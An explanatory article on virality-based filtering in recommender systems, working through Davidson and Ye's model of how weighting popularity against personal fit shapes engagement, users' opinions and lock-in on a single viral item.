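# Virality-based filtering in recommender systems: weighing what is popular with everyone against what suits each user

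## What recommenders do and where popularity comes in

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a person sees next from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Shops, video services, news sites and social networks all use them. Most recommenders score every candidate item and show those with the highest scores. The score can reflect how well an item fits this particular user, how popular it is with all users, or a weighted sum of both. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, built a mathematical model of endless-scroll feeds such as TikTok's For You page that uses a weighted sum. They called the popularity part "virality-based filtering".

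A recommender works from a log of which items people viewed, bought, shared or skipped, and how long they stayed. It uses the log to estimate how likely a user is to react to an item. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write this estimate as a function s(u, i, c), the expected value of showing item i to user u in context c, which may include the time of day, the place and the device. The system computes s for a large set of candidates, sorts them and returns the top of the list. On an endless-scroll feed, the list is in effect one item long, since the app plays a video immediately and the user either watches or swipes on.

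The reactions in the log are usually called "engagement". A like is explicit engagement, while the seconds a user spends on a video are implicit engagement. Most platforms learn mainly from implicit signals. Engagement is not the same as satisfaction, because people also engage with things they find offensive or enraging, as De Pasquale and colleagues note, and a log of clicks and viewing times doesn't show whether they enjoyed what they saw.

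### Three ways to choose a film

De Pasquale and colleagues explain one recommendation method using the example of a viewer named Peter, who has liked three films. This section extends the example to the other methods, with a few invented details.

Content-based filtering scores an item for Peter from his own past reactions to similar items. Suppose the three films are all courtroom dramas. The system stores the genre, cast and year of every film, so it finds a fourth courtroom drama and puts it at the top of his recommendations. The method doesn't use anyone else's behaviour, so it can recommend a new film that no one has watched yet. The drawback is that Peter keeps getting similar films.

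Collaborative filtering looks for people whose histories resemble Peter's and ignores what the films are about. In the original example, three other users liked the same three films as Peter. All three also liked *Forrest Gump* and two liked *Pulp Fiction*, so the system recommends *Forrest Gump* to Peter first and *Pulp Fiction* second. A later version, matrix factorisation, instead assigns each user and each film a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers, fitted to past behaviour. To score a film for Peter, the system multiplies his numbers by the film's, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Large current systems feed both item descriptions and behaviour into neural networks, so the two methods are less distinct in practice than in textbooks.

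The unpersonalised popularity list needs no information about Peter. If a superhero film is the most watched title on the service, it appears first for Peter and everyone else. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) formalises this by giving every user the same representation and setting an item's value to the number of interactions it has had so far.

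### Popularity and virality

An all-time count of likes favours older items, which have had longer to collect them. For example, a film might have 10,000 likes, 50 of them from this week, while a new clip has 600, all from this week. The film ranks higher on the all-time count, but if users gave 1,000 likes in total this week, the clip received 60% of them and the film 5%. Virality, in the everyday sense, means quickly gaining a large share of recent attention.

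Most published popularity lists give more weight to recent popularity. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) gives the example of Amazon's best-seller list, which Amazon updates hourly. The social network X's help page *Trends Recommendations* explains that Trends picks out subjects attracting attention at the moment and leaves out those with long-standing or daily popularity. The virality share in Davidson and Ye's model also measures recent popularity, but not how fast it grew. It is the fraction of all recent likes that went to one item, so an item that has held 60% for months scores the same as one that jumped there from nothing.

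Popularity lists can predict users' choices better when they count only recent ratings. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems*, using 20 years of ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They hid each user's last rating and checked whether a list of the ten most popular films included the hidden film, for 29,431 ratings from the final five years. A list ranked by the all-time number of ratings included it 4.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a list ranked by the number of ratings in the preceding month. Across their four accuracy measures, the recent list scored about 70% to 83% higher. Some of that improvement has little to do with recency, because the all-time count covered the whole dataset and could recommend films that had not yet appeared when the user was choosing.

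### Why designers use popularity

*Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account of recommendation at Netflix, treats popularity as the obvious baseline for a recommender to improve on, because on average a person is most likely to watch what most other people are watching. It also calls popularity "the opposite of personalization".

Popularity matters most when the system has the least information. A new user has no history for content-based or collaborative filtering to use. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and they commonly recommend popular items as a stopgap. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that a new user probably knows the popular titles and can rate them immediately, although these ratings provide little information because most people like those titles. Familiar items among the suggestions can also help a user trust the rest.

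Ji and colleagues found that their recent-popularity list predicted best for the people who had rated the fewest films, while heavy raters tended to follow their own interests. This is weaker evidence than it seems about newcomers, the case designers care about, because the MovieLens data exclude anyone with fewer than 20 ratings.

Some events matter to many people at once, whatever their histories. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) gives the example of a big hurricane approaching a densely populated area, which raises interest in documentaries and films about natural disasters for a few days. A viewer who has only watched comedies may share that interest, though nothing in their record would have predicted it. Netflix found that trends lasting from a few minutes to a few days predicted viewing well, especially when combined with personal signals. Breaking news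 is an even clearer example of something that interests people with different histories at the same time.

One person's data are also sparse and noisy. Several members of a household may share an account, and even deliberate ratings vary. Amatriain mentions the "magic barrier", a limit on accuracy set by this natural variability, and says that it was fairly close to the target of the Netflix Prize, Netflix's million-dollar contest in predicting ratings. A count over a million users averages out such noise, but only if the users react more or less independently. A recommender that shows everyone the current favourite makes them less independent.

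### The weighted sum

Designers therefore tend to mix. A service can keep the ingredients apart, with one row of popular titles and another of personal picks, or it can blend them inside a single score. Blending is the weighted hybrid, and Amatriain gives its simplest form:

score(u, v) = w₁ · p(v) + w₂ · r(u, v) + b

Here p(v) is the popularity of video v, r(u, v) is the rating the system predicts user u would give it, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The constant b is the same for every video, so it does not affect the order. Because p does not depend on u, the popularity part is the same for all users, and any difference between two people's rankings must come from r.

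If the weights add up to 1, a single number describes the mix. Peter's two candidates show what it does, with invented values between 0 and 1:

| Film | Popularity | Fit for Peter | Score with popularity weight 0.3 | Score with popularity weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhero film | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Courtroom drama | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

At a weight of 0.3, Peter gets the courtroom drama, and at 0.5 he gets the superhero film. The order flips at about 0.43, even though nothing about Peter or the films has changed. Netflix used blends of this sort. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that the company's general-purpose ranking algorithm worked better with "a pretty healthy dose" of unpersonalised popularity. That algorithm had to rank any part of the catalogue, which limited how personal it could be.

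### The closed loop

The popularity and fit values, treated as fixed so far, change in a running system because recommendations affect what people do, and what people do becomes the data for the next recommendations. Engineers call this a closed loop, and it operates even if nobody's tastes change. An item that the system shows more often collects more likes, which make it look more relevant, so the system shows it even more often.

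The loop may also involve people's opinions. De Pasquale and colleagues give a version simple enough to work through by hand. Opinions range from 0 to 1. The recommender shows content with stance 1 to every user above 0.5 and content with stance 0 to everyone else, and each item moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards its stance. If that fraction is one tenth, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 move to 0.595 and 0.405 after one item. After ten items, they are at about 0.84 and 0.16, and the gap between them has grown from 0.10 to almost 0.70.

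In the model, replacing some recommendations with random ones keeps users away from the extremes. It also lowers engagement, because the model's users engage only with what they agree with, a simplification that De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge. The drift follows almost directly from a rule that recommends only the extremes, so the example illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence that real feeds behave this way.

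### From one reader to a crowd

Davidson and Ye's model is one of a few more careful versions of this loop. They all update opinions with some form of a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, in which a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the stance of whatever has just reached them. The weight on the initial opinion represents how attached the person is to old beliefs.

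Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled one reader of a news aggregator. The reader's opinion lies between −1 and 1, and every article takes one of two opposed positions, −1 or +1. The reader clicks with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × position, so a reader at 0.6 clicks on 80% of the +1 headlines and 20% of the −1 headlines. The aggregator tracks the click rate for each position and recommends the one with the higher rate, except in a small fraction ε of cases, when it recommends the other. Every headline shifts the reader's opinion, whether or not the reader clicks on it. Rossi and colleagues deliberately made the reader absorb all news alike, so that any slant must come from the recommendations.

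In the simulations the aggregator settles into recommending mostly one position. The reader's expected opinion then approaches

(a · o₀ ± c · (1 − 2ε)) / (a + c)

where o₀ is the initial opinion, a is its weight and c is the weight of each new article. The sign is plus if the aggregator has settled on +1 articles. One of their settings has a = c = 0.15, o₀ = 0.30 and ε = 0.05. The formula then puts the reader at 0.60 if the aggregator settles on +1 and at −0.30 if it settles on −1, and both happen. Articles picked at random would leave the same reader at 0.15. The click rates that go with these outcomes are 77%, 63.5% and 50%.

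For most parameter choices, opinions ended further from zero than they began, which Rossi and colleagues call polarisation. Opinions further from zero also brought more clicks. Raising ε reduced both the distortion and the gain in clicks, so an operator who wants less distortion has to accept fewer clicks. The model covers a single reader with no friends and no other source of news. Rossi and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which people's social connections filtered ideological content more than the curation algorithm did.

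Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, modelled a large population and let items take any stance. Their recommender repeats whatever has earned the best reaction from a user so far, and at fixed intervals it tries a new item at random. The main finding is that individual opinions can change substantially while the population's overall distribution stays the same. In the limiting case, the recommender tries only one random item per user and repeats it forever, and users have almost no attachment to their initial opinions. Each user then drifts to the stance of that item. If the stances on offer have the same bell-shaped distribution as the initial opinions, the population ends up with the distribution it began with. Surveys of the overall distribution before and after would show no change, although the root-mean-square shift in users'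 opinions is about 1.4 standard deviations.

In their simulations of less extreme cases, the settings with the largest individual shifts still tended to show the smallest change in the overall distribution when attachment to initial opinions was weak. This discrepancy shrank as attachment grew. It matters when interpreting Davidson and Ye's results because they measure polarisation as the spread of opinions around the population's average, which can stay the same while individuals swap positions.

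Davidson and Ye kept the same population and range of stances but modelled behaviour in more detail. Their 500 users can like an item, dislike it or do neither, and the longer they watch it, the further their opinions move. The recommender combines each user's past likes and watch rates with the virality share, which is in effect a measure of recent popularity among all users. Davidson and Ye describe this share as the collaborative element of the system, but that stretches the term, because the share pools everyone's likes without trying to find similar users. The two-page conference version of their paper lists collaborative filtering among the features still to add.

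Including virality in an item's score links users' feedback loops. In the models of Rossi and Lanzetti, a user's reactions affect only that user's later recommendations, so each user has a separate loop. When virality is part of the score, a like from one user in a population of 500 raises the item's score for the other 499.

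## How one score combines personal fit with virality

Davidson and Ye's conference abstract, *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System and Users’ Opinion Dynamics*, outlines a closed loop, and each time step of the model is one pass through it. Users react to an item, their opinions shift, and the recommender updates its scores and picks each user's next item. The full paper has a formula for each stage. Together, the formulas determine how large the virality weight ω must be for a popular item to outrank the one that suits a user best.

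### Opinions and stances

A user's opinion x on a single topic is a number from −1 to 1. Davidson and Ye use the example statement that COVID-19 vaccinations are safe and effective, where −1 is complete rejection, 0 is neutral and 1 is complete support. Each item has a fixed stance s on the same scale. An item represents any content with that stance, so the recommender can show a user the same item hundreds of times, and a position goes viral rather than a particular video.

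The items divide the scale evenly. The experiments on ω use 11 of them, at −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1. For k items, the stance of item number j should be

s = 2(j − 1)/(k − 1) − 1

The formula printed in the full paper has n, the number of users, where it should have k. With 500 users and 11 items, it would put every stance between −1 and −0.96, but according to the paper, the items cover the whole scale. The list of symbols also mistakenly gives the range of a recommended item's stance as 0 to 1, while the description of the model uses −1 to 1. In the later conference abstract, Davidson and Ye use −1 to 1 for both opinions and stances.

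### What the user does

Each of the user's three possible reactions has a payoff that depends on d, the difference between the user's opinion and the item's stance:

- like: ½ + ½ cos(1.5d)
- dislike: ½ − ½ cos(1.5d)
- neither: ½ − ½ cos(3d)

The payoff for a like is highest when the item matches the user's opinion exactly, and the payoff for a dislike is highest when the two are far apart. The payoff for doing nothing is highest at a distance of about 1, half the length of the scale. Users don't always choose the option with the highest payoff. The chance of each reaction is proportional to exp(β × payoff), where exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The parameter β measures how reliably users choose the best option. When β is zero, they choose at random. Davidson and Ye set it to 9, which makes users almost always rational but leaves some room for spontaneity.

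Under the formulas, a user with an opinion of 0.6 has a 99.98% chance of liking an item at 0.6. They have an 85% chance of liking a neutral item and a 14% chance of not reacting to it. They ignore an item at −0.4 about 98% of the time and dislike an item at −1 about 97% of the time.

The watch rate w is the fraction of the item that the user watches:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−5·x·s))

How much of an item a user watches depends on the product of the user's opinion and the item's stance, not the distance between them. If the two have the same sign, the user watches more than half, and watches more as either the opinion or the stance gets stronger. If the signs differ, the user watches less than half. A user with an opinion of 0.6 watches 86% of an item with a stance of 0.6 and 14% of an item with a stance of −0.6.

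Under the product rule, everyone watches exactly half of a neutral item, even neutral users who agree with it completely. Davidson and Ye acknowledge this as a limitation. A mild supporter at 0.2 watches 55% of an item that matches their opinion but 73% of an item at 1, even though they are unlikely to like it.

Opinions then change according to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, with the watch rate deciding how much the item counts:

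new opinion = λ·[w·s + (1 − w)·x] + (1 − λ)·x₀

Here x₀ is the user's initial opinion, and λ is the user's susceptibility to influence. The main experiments use λ = 0.9, so the initial opinion gets only a tenth of the weight. If the user's initial and current opinions are both 0.6 and they see a neutral item, their new opinion is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6) + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33, a drop of almost half. If the user then saw only neutral items, their opinion would settle at about 0.11.

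Real people rarely change their minds this fast. Davidson and Ye repeated their simulations with λ = 0.2, where the same neutral item moves the user only from 0.6 to 0.54. The recommender then influenced opinions much less, though they report similar overall patterns. The update rule doesn't include the user's reaction, so even an item the user dislikes pulls them towards its stance, by an amount that depends on how long they watched.

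### What the recommender records

The recommender has no direct access to users' opinions. For each user and item, it keeps a like rate A, which is the number of times the user has liked the item divided by the number of times the recommender has shown it to them. An item the user has never seen gets A = 0. A dislike counts only as the absence of a like, so the recommender doesn't distinguish between a user who dislikes an item and one who ignores it.

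The printed definitions contain another small error. They count likes through the current step but showings only through the step before, so an item liked on both of its first two showings would have a like rate of 2. The paper says that A lies between 0 and 1, so both counts must be meant to cover the same steps.

The recommender also averages the user's watch rates for the item and passes the average, w̄, through an S-shaped curve:

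B = ½ + ½ tanh(5(w̄ − 0.25))

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle, which here falls at a watch rate of 25%. Davidson and Ye took that threshold from an audit of TikTok by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman, who found in 2022 that watching at least a quarter of a video significantly affected later recommendations. The curve turns watch rates into these values:

| Average watch rate | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
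|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed watch rate B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The average of A and B is the personal score. Both come from this user's own behaviour, and both cover the user's whole history.

The virality share C uses everyone's likes and only recent ones:

C = likes for this item in the last δ steps / likes for all items in the last δ steps

The main experiments on ω use a memory window δ of 5 steps. Likes from the current step enter the count one step later. Each of the 500 users can give at most one like per step, so the window holds at most 2,500 likes. When the window is nearly full, one more like for an item raises its share by about 0.0004. The same like can change the user's own like rate far more, but the change in C applies to all 500 users.

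How quickly each measure changes also matters. After 800 steps, a user's like rate for a frequently shown item reflects hundreds of showings, so the next one hardly changes it, while the virality share can change completely in five steps.

### From the records to the next item

The recommender combines the three quantities into one score for each user and item:

P = (1 − ω)·(A + B)/2 + ω·C

At ω = 0 the score is the personal score, and at ω = 1 it is the virality share. The paper calls P a "payoff or utility", the same word it uses for the user's reasons to like or dislike something, but P is the recommender's payoff. A high P means that the user tends to like and watch an item, that many other people have recently liked it, or both. P doesn't measure money or how much the user benefits. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* presents a theoretical model in which some changes to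 content that raise engagement make users happier and others make them less happy.

The recommender draws an item at random, with each item's chance proportional to exp(α·P), so the item with the highest P is the most likely to appear but isn't guaranteed to. This is the same softmax rule that governs the user's reactions, with the softmax parameter α in place of β. How much likelier one item is than another depends only on the difference between their scores. At α = 7, the value in the experiments on ω, an item that scores 0.1 higher than another is twice as likely to appear, and an item that scores 0.5 higher is 33 times as likely. A lead of 0.1 makes an item 1.2 times as likely at α = 2 and 7.4 times as likely at α = 20. Davidson and Ye chose 7 because it produced high engagement and still left some variety in what users saw.

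### The break-even weight

Suppose that a user's favourite has a higher personal score than some viral item, while the viral item has a higher virality share. If ω is small the favourite scores higher, and if ω is large the viral item does. They tie when

(1 − ω) × (gap in personal score) = ω × (gap in virality share)

The left side is the favourite's advantage and the right side is the viral item's. Solving for ω gives the break-even weight:

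ω* = gap in personal score / (gap in personal score + gap in virality share)

The same rule applies to Peter's two films. The courtroom drama led by 0.6 on personal fit and the superhero film led by 0.8 on popularity, so the order flipped at a popularity weight of 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. If the viral item also has the higher personal score, it leads at every weight.

The softmax parameter doesn't appear in the formula, because the softmax rule never changes which item is more likely. It does affect how much crossing the break-even point matters. The viral item's chance divided by the favourite's chance is

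exp(α × (ω − ω*) × (gap in personal score + gap in virality share))

At ω = ω* this equals 1, so the two items are equally likely. How fast it moves away from 1 depends on α and the size of the gaps.

### A user at 0.6

The user with an opinion of 0.6 makes a convenient example. Suppose that their opinion stays there and that the recommender has shown them every item many times. The like rate for each item then approaches the chance of a like, and the average watch rate equals the value from the watch formula. With the paper's settings, the eleven items score as follows:

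| Stance | Like rate A | Watch rate | Transformed watch rate B | Personal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.86 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.65 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| 0 | 0.852 | 0.50 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
| −0.2 | 0.155 | 0.35 | 0.740 | 0.447 |
| −0.4 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.454 | 0.235 |
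| −0.6 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 0.253 | 0.130 |
| −0.8 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.159 | 0.082 |
| −1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.059 |

The item at 0.6, which matches the user's opinion, can serve as the favourite, although the item at 0.8 scores higher in the fourth decimal place because the user watches slightly more of it. The neutral item is the viral one, and its personal score is about 0.110 lower than the favourite's.

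If the neutral item has 20% of recent likes and each of the other ten has 8%, the gap in virality share is 0.12, so ω* = 0.110/(0.110 + 0.12) ≈ 0.48. If the neutral item instead has 90% and the other ten have 1% each, the gap is 0.89 and ω* falls to about 0.11.

The next table gives the scores and the resulting chances at ω = 0.3 and ω = 0.7, with α = 7 and all eleven items in the draw.

| Virality shares: neutral item, each other item | ω | Score of favourite | Score of neutral item | Chance of favourite | Chance of neutral item |
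|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.723 | 0.682 | 17% | 13% |
| 0.20, 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 14% | 19% |
| 0.90, 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.702 | 0.892 | 11% | 43% |
| 0.90, 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.307 | 0.896 | 1.5% | 91% |

With the mild lead, the neutral item overtakes the favourite as ω rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but little changes for the user. Even at 0.7, about two thirds of recommendations come from the five items on the user's side of the scale. The favourite never gets more than about a sixth of the recommendations because its four neighbours score almost as well. With the large lead, the neutral item is already well ahead at 0.3, and at 0.7 the user sees hardly anything else.

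The break-even weight also depends on the user's recorded behavior. If the recommender has never shown the user the neutral item, the like rate is 0 and B is about 0.08, with the missing watch rate treated as zero. The break-even weight is then about 0.89 with the mild lead and 0.52 with the large one. A single showing can change the weight a lot, because the like rate jumps to 1 if the user likes the item and stays at 0 otherwise. With the mild lead, the break-even weight falls to 0.23 after one like, but only to 0.82 after a showing without a like. Chance therefore strongly affects which users a popular item can win over in the early steps of a simulation.

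Users with different opinions have very different break-even weights, even after many showings. The same calculation, with the item that matches each user's opinion as the favourite, gives:

| User's opinion | Personal score of matching item | Personal score of neutral item | ω* with shares 0.20 and 0.08 | ω* with shares 0.90 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.994 | 0.959 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
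| 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.540 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Most of the difference between users at 0.6 and 0.8 comes from the like formula. The chance that a user likes a neutral item is 85% at a distance of 0.6 and 16% at a distance of 0.8, because at 0.8 doing nothing has the higher payoff. The same value of ω can therefore put the neutral item ahead for moderate users and far behind for committed ones. The model gives everyone the same ω, whereas some recommenders learn a separate weight for each user.

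Holding the opinion at 0.6 simplifies the arithmetic, but in the full model the opinion changes after almost every item. Viewing the neutral item once moves this user's opinion to 0.33, where the chance of liking the next neutral item is 99.8%, while viewing the item at 0.8 once moves it to about 0.77, where that chance is 24%. The items the recommender shows therefore make the neutral item easier or harder to promote to the same person later.

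Davidson and Ye chose the shapes of the curves and most of the settings themselves, so none of these numbers are measurements. They list comparison with real-world data as future work. A different like curve would move the jump between 0.6 and 0.8 somewhere else. The break-even formula is more general, since it holds for any weighted sum of two scores.

### Why equal weights don't mean equal influence

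At ω = 0.5 the formula multiplies both terms by one half, but the personal term can still contribute more to the score. Davidson and Ye treat the terms as comparable because both range from 0 to 1. However, the virality shares of all items must add up to 1, while a user can have a high personal score for many items at once. The personal scores of the user at 0.6 add up to about 6.8. With eleven items, the average virality share is 0.09.

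Each term's influence on the choice of item depends on how much it differs between items. For this user, the personal score runs from 0.06 to almost 1.00, so at ω = 0.5 it can separate two items by up to 0.47 points of P. With the mild lead, the virality shares run only from 0.08 to 0.20 and can separate two items by 0.06. Personal fit is almost eight times as influential despite the equal weights. If the neutral item's share rises to 0.90, virality can separate two items by about 0.45, and the two terms have nearly the same influence. Virality therefore matters more in practice as likes become more concentrated, even if nobody changes ω, and lock-in depends on this feedback.

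If all items have the same virality share, the virality term adds the same amount to every score without changing their order. Raising ω still shrinks the differences in personal score, which makes recommendations under the softmax rule more random. This is equivalent to lowering α. At α = 7 and ω = 0.5, personal differences count only as much as they would at α = 3.5 with no virality term.

With the mild lead, the user at 0.6 gets about 2% of recommendations from the five items on the opposite side of the scale when ω = 0.3, 13% when ω = 0.7, and 41% when ω = 1. The neutral item's chance of being recommended is about 19% at both ω = 0.7 and ω = 1. So when likes are spread fairly evenly and α is 7, a recommender that relies entirely on virality comes closer to picking at random than to showing everyone the viral item.

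The effect of a given ω also depends on the number of items, because the average virality share is 0.5 with two items, 0.09 with eleven and 0.05 with twenty-one, while personal scores stay on the same scale. If a designer replaces one item with two near-identical ones and users split their likes evenly between them, each has half the original virality share but can keep the full personal score.

A designer could put both terms on the same scale by dividing each user's personal scores by their total, so that those scores also add up to 1. For the user at 0.6, the gap between the favourite and the neutral item would shrink from 0.110 to 0.016. The break-even weight would fall from 0.48 to 0.12 with the mild lead, and from 0.11 to 0.02 with the large one. Neither version is the correct one, but a value of ω means little without the scale of the two terms. A platform that uses a different score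 can't infer its own threshold from the threshold of 0.5 in this model.

### Half-watched items

The watch curve makes it easier for neutral items to overtake a user's favourite. Everyone watches half of a neutral item, and the curve turns that 50% into 0.92, so the item's personal score is only about 0.04 lower than if the user had watched to the end. For the user at 0.6, about two thirds of the favourite's lead comes from likes and one third from watch time.

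If the recommender used the raw watch rate instead of B, the user's favourite would have a personal score of 0.929 and the neutral item 0.676, a gap of 0.253 instead of 0.110. The break-even weight would rise from 0.48 to 0.68 with the mild lead and from 0.11 to 0.22 with the large one. The conversion of watch time therefore considerably affects how much virality weight a neutral item needs, even though the conversion has nothing to do with virality.

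The curve cuts B below one half only when an item's watch rate is under 25%. For the user at 0.6, that happens only at stances below about −0.37. Items clearly on the other side lose most of their watch-time score, while neutral items keep nearly all of it.

Watch time also makes the personal score favour items further from the centre, although the curve keeps this effect small. For a user at 0.2, the item that matches their opinion has a long-run personal score of 0.976. The item at 0.6 scores 0.988, because the user watches more of it and likes it almost as reliably. At ω = 0 and α = 7, the recommender would show this user the item at 0.6 about 9% more often than the matching item, and each view of it would move their opinion further from the centre.

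## What happens as the weight on virality rises

The tables for the user at 0.6 held that user's opinion and all the virality shares fixed. Davidson and Ye have no formula for when an item goes viral if both can change. They left finding one to future work and simulated the model instead.

Davidson and Ye tested the effect of ω with 500 users, who each viewed 1,000 items one after another. The experiment used 11 stances, a softmax parameter α of 7 and a memory window δ of 5 steps. Davidson and Ye raised ω from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged 50 runs of each setting, because the users' reactions and the recommender's picks both involve chance.

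They repeated this for two starting populations, both with an average opinion close to 0. In the neutral population, most people start near the middle, and the standard deviation of opinions is 0.378. The two-peaked population starts divided, with a standard deviation of 0.524.

Davidson and Ye measure engagement by the average watch rate and the percentage of the 500,000 recommendations in a run that earned a like. They measure opinions by polarisation and radicalisation. Polarisation is twice the average distance between a user's opinion and the population's mean. Radicalisation is the average squared opinion, so it depends on distance from 0 rather than from the mean. Both are given as percentage changes from the start of a run to its end, which makes increases in the neutral population look large. That population's radicalisation starts at about 0.14, compared with 0.27 for the two-peaked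 population, so it would have to almost double to reach the two-peaked population's starting level.

### The change at one half

As ω rises from 0 to 0.5, engagement falls slightly because some users start to receive items that don't match their opinions. At these low weights, users also end the run further apart and more extreme than they began, especially in the neutral population. This happens because the recommender gives most users items on their own side of the opinion scale, which move their opinions towards the extremes.

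At a weight of around 0.5, the pattern changes abruptly. Likes start to rise again, the average watch rate approaches 50%, and polarisation and radicalisation drop well below their starting values. Davidson and Ye compare this to a phase transition, a sudden change of state such as freezing.

Everyone in the model watches exactly half of a neutral item, so Davidson and Ye conjecture that an average watch rate near 50% means the recommender is showing the neutral item to almost everyone. They also measured what fraction of all likes in a run went to the most-liked item. With a memory window longer than one step, no item dominated when ω was below 0.5.

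Likes recover because users' opinions move toward the neutral item, while the recommender gets no better at finding what they originally wanted. Under the update rule with λ = 0.9, a user who sees only the neutral item settles at about 18% of their initial opinion. A user who starts at 0.9 ends near 0.16 and likes the neutral item almost every time.

The runs with λ = 0.2 fit this explanation. In these runs, the same user settles at 0.8 and has only a 16% chance of liking the neutral item. Davidson and Ye report that at high ω the two populations reach the same level of likes with λ = 0.9 but not with λ = 0.2, because the viral item changes the divided population's opinions less when λ is 0.2.

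### Lock-in

Lock-in comes from the closed loop in the virality share. Likes raise an item's score for all 500 users, so it is shown more often and gets more likes. A lead in likes keeps growing only if it produces an even bigger lead in recommendations, which depends on the product αω.

A simplified calculation shows roughly where this happens. Suppose that every user has the same personal score for every item and is equally likely to like whichever one appears. The personal part of the score then makes no difference, and an item's share of likes equals its share of recommendations, p. For the shares to stay as they are, they must satisfy

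p = softmax(αωp)

In words, each item's share must equal exp(αω × its share) divided by the sum of the same expression over all items. An even spread always satisfies this. To look for a locked-in state, give one item the share p and let the other k − 1 items split the rest equally. The condition becomes

αω = (k − 1) · ln[(k − 1)p / (1 − p)] / (kp − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 11 items, the right-hand side is never smaller than about 4.69, a value it reaches when p is 74%. No locked-in state exists if αω is below that. At α = 7, ω therefore has to be at least 0.67.

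Above the threshold there are two solutions for p. The lower one is a tipping point and the higher one is where a winning item ends up:

| ω (α = 7, 11 items) | Share at which an item takes off | Share it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none is high enough | – |
| 0.7 | 57% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 99% |

Suppose ω = 0.8, the recommender remembers only the latest step, and one item has 45% of the likes. That item gets 48% of the next recommendations, then 52%, 58%, 68% and 79%. An item that starts with 35% gets 33%, then 30%, 27% and 23%, and falls back to an even share of 9%.

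The even spread remains stable as ω rises. If one item gains a tiny lead, the next step multiplies that lead by αω/k, so it shrinks as long as αω is less than k, the number of items. With α = 7 and 11 items, that holds even at ω = 1. The same settings can therefore produce either a varied feed or a feed with one item, depending on what happened earlier. Lowering ω from 0.8 to 0.7, for example, would not break an existing lock-in.

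Physicists know this equation from the mean-field Potts model, in which each of many particles takes one of several states and tends to match the others. *Continuous- and discrete-time Glauber dynamics* (2013) solves it the same way, by assuming that all states but one are equally common, and finds that the change is gradual with two states and abrupt with three or more. *Glauber Dynamics for the mean-field Potts Model* (2012) proves that with three or more states, the locked-in solution appears while the even spread is still stable.

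### Why the simulated threshold is lower

The simulations change at a lower weight than 0.67, around 0.5 or 0.6. They also lock in reliably, which they wouldn't do if the items were identical. When the window holds 2,500 likes, chance typically moves an item's share only about 0.6 percentage points from the even 9%, far short of the 24% needed at ω = 1. Something the simplification omits must raise one item's share.

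The most obvious possible explanation is that the items aren't equally likeable. In the first step, the recommender picks at random and users still have their initial opinions. For the neutral population, the like formula then gives the neutral item about 14% of all likes and each of the two extreme items between 3% and 4%. The extreme items therefore hardly compete, and the threshold falls when fewer items compete. It would be 0.58 with seven equally likeable items and 0.51 with five.

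Users' opinions also move towards the items the recommender shows them. As the neutral item becomes more popular, it draws users towards the centre, where they like it more and like distant items less, so it starts to rank higher in their personal scores too. Only the most committed users resist this for long, and few users in the model stay committed for long at λ = 0.9.

These effects seem large enough to explain the difference, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes. It is probably a coincidence that the two weights are also equal at 0.5. As the previous section showed, equal weights don't give the two terms equal influence, and the threshold moves when other settings change.

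Sharp thresholds also appear in models with quite different users. In *Learning from Viral Content* (Dasaratha and He, 2022), users arrive one at a time and try to work out which of two answers to a question is true. Each user posts a news story that is more likely to be right than wrong, sees a feed of earlier stories and shares some of them. The virality weight is the probability that the platform fills a slot in the feed by picking a story in proportion to its popularity, rather than at random.

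In one worked example, 55% of stories are true, a feed holds seven stories, and each user shares three that agree with the majority of the feed. When the virality weight is below about 0.76, true stories always end up more popular than false ones. At 0.76, another stable state becomes possible, in which false stories hold about 70% of all popularity. This state sustains itself because users who see mostly false stories share false stories, which the next users then see. Which state the platform reaches depends on chance early on.

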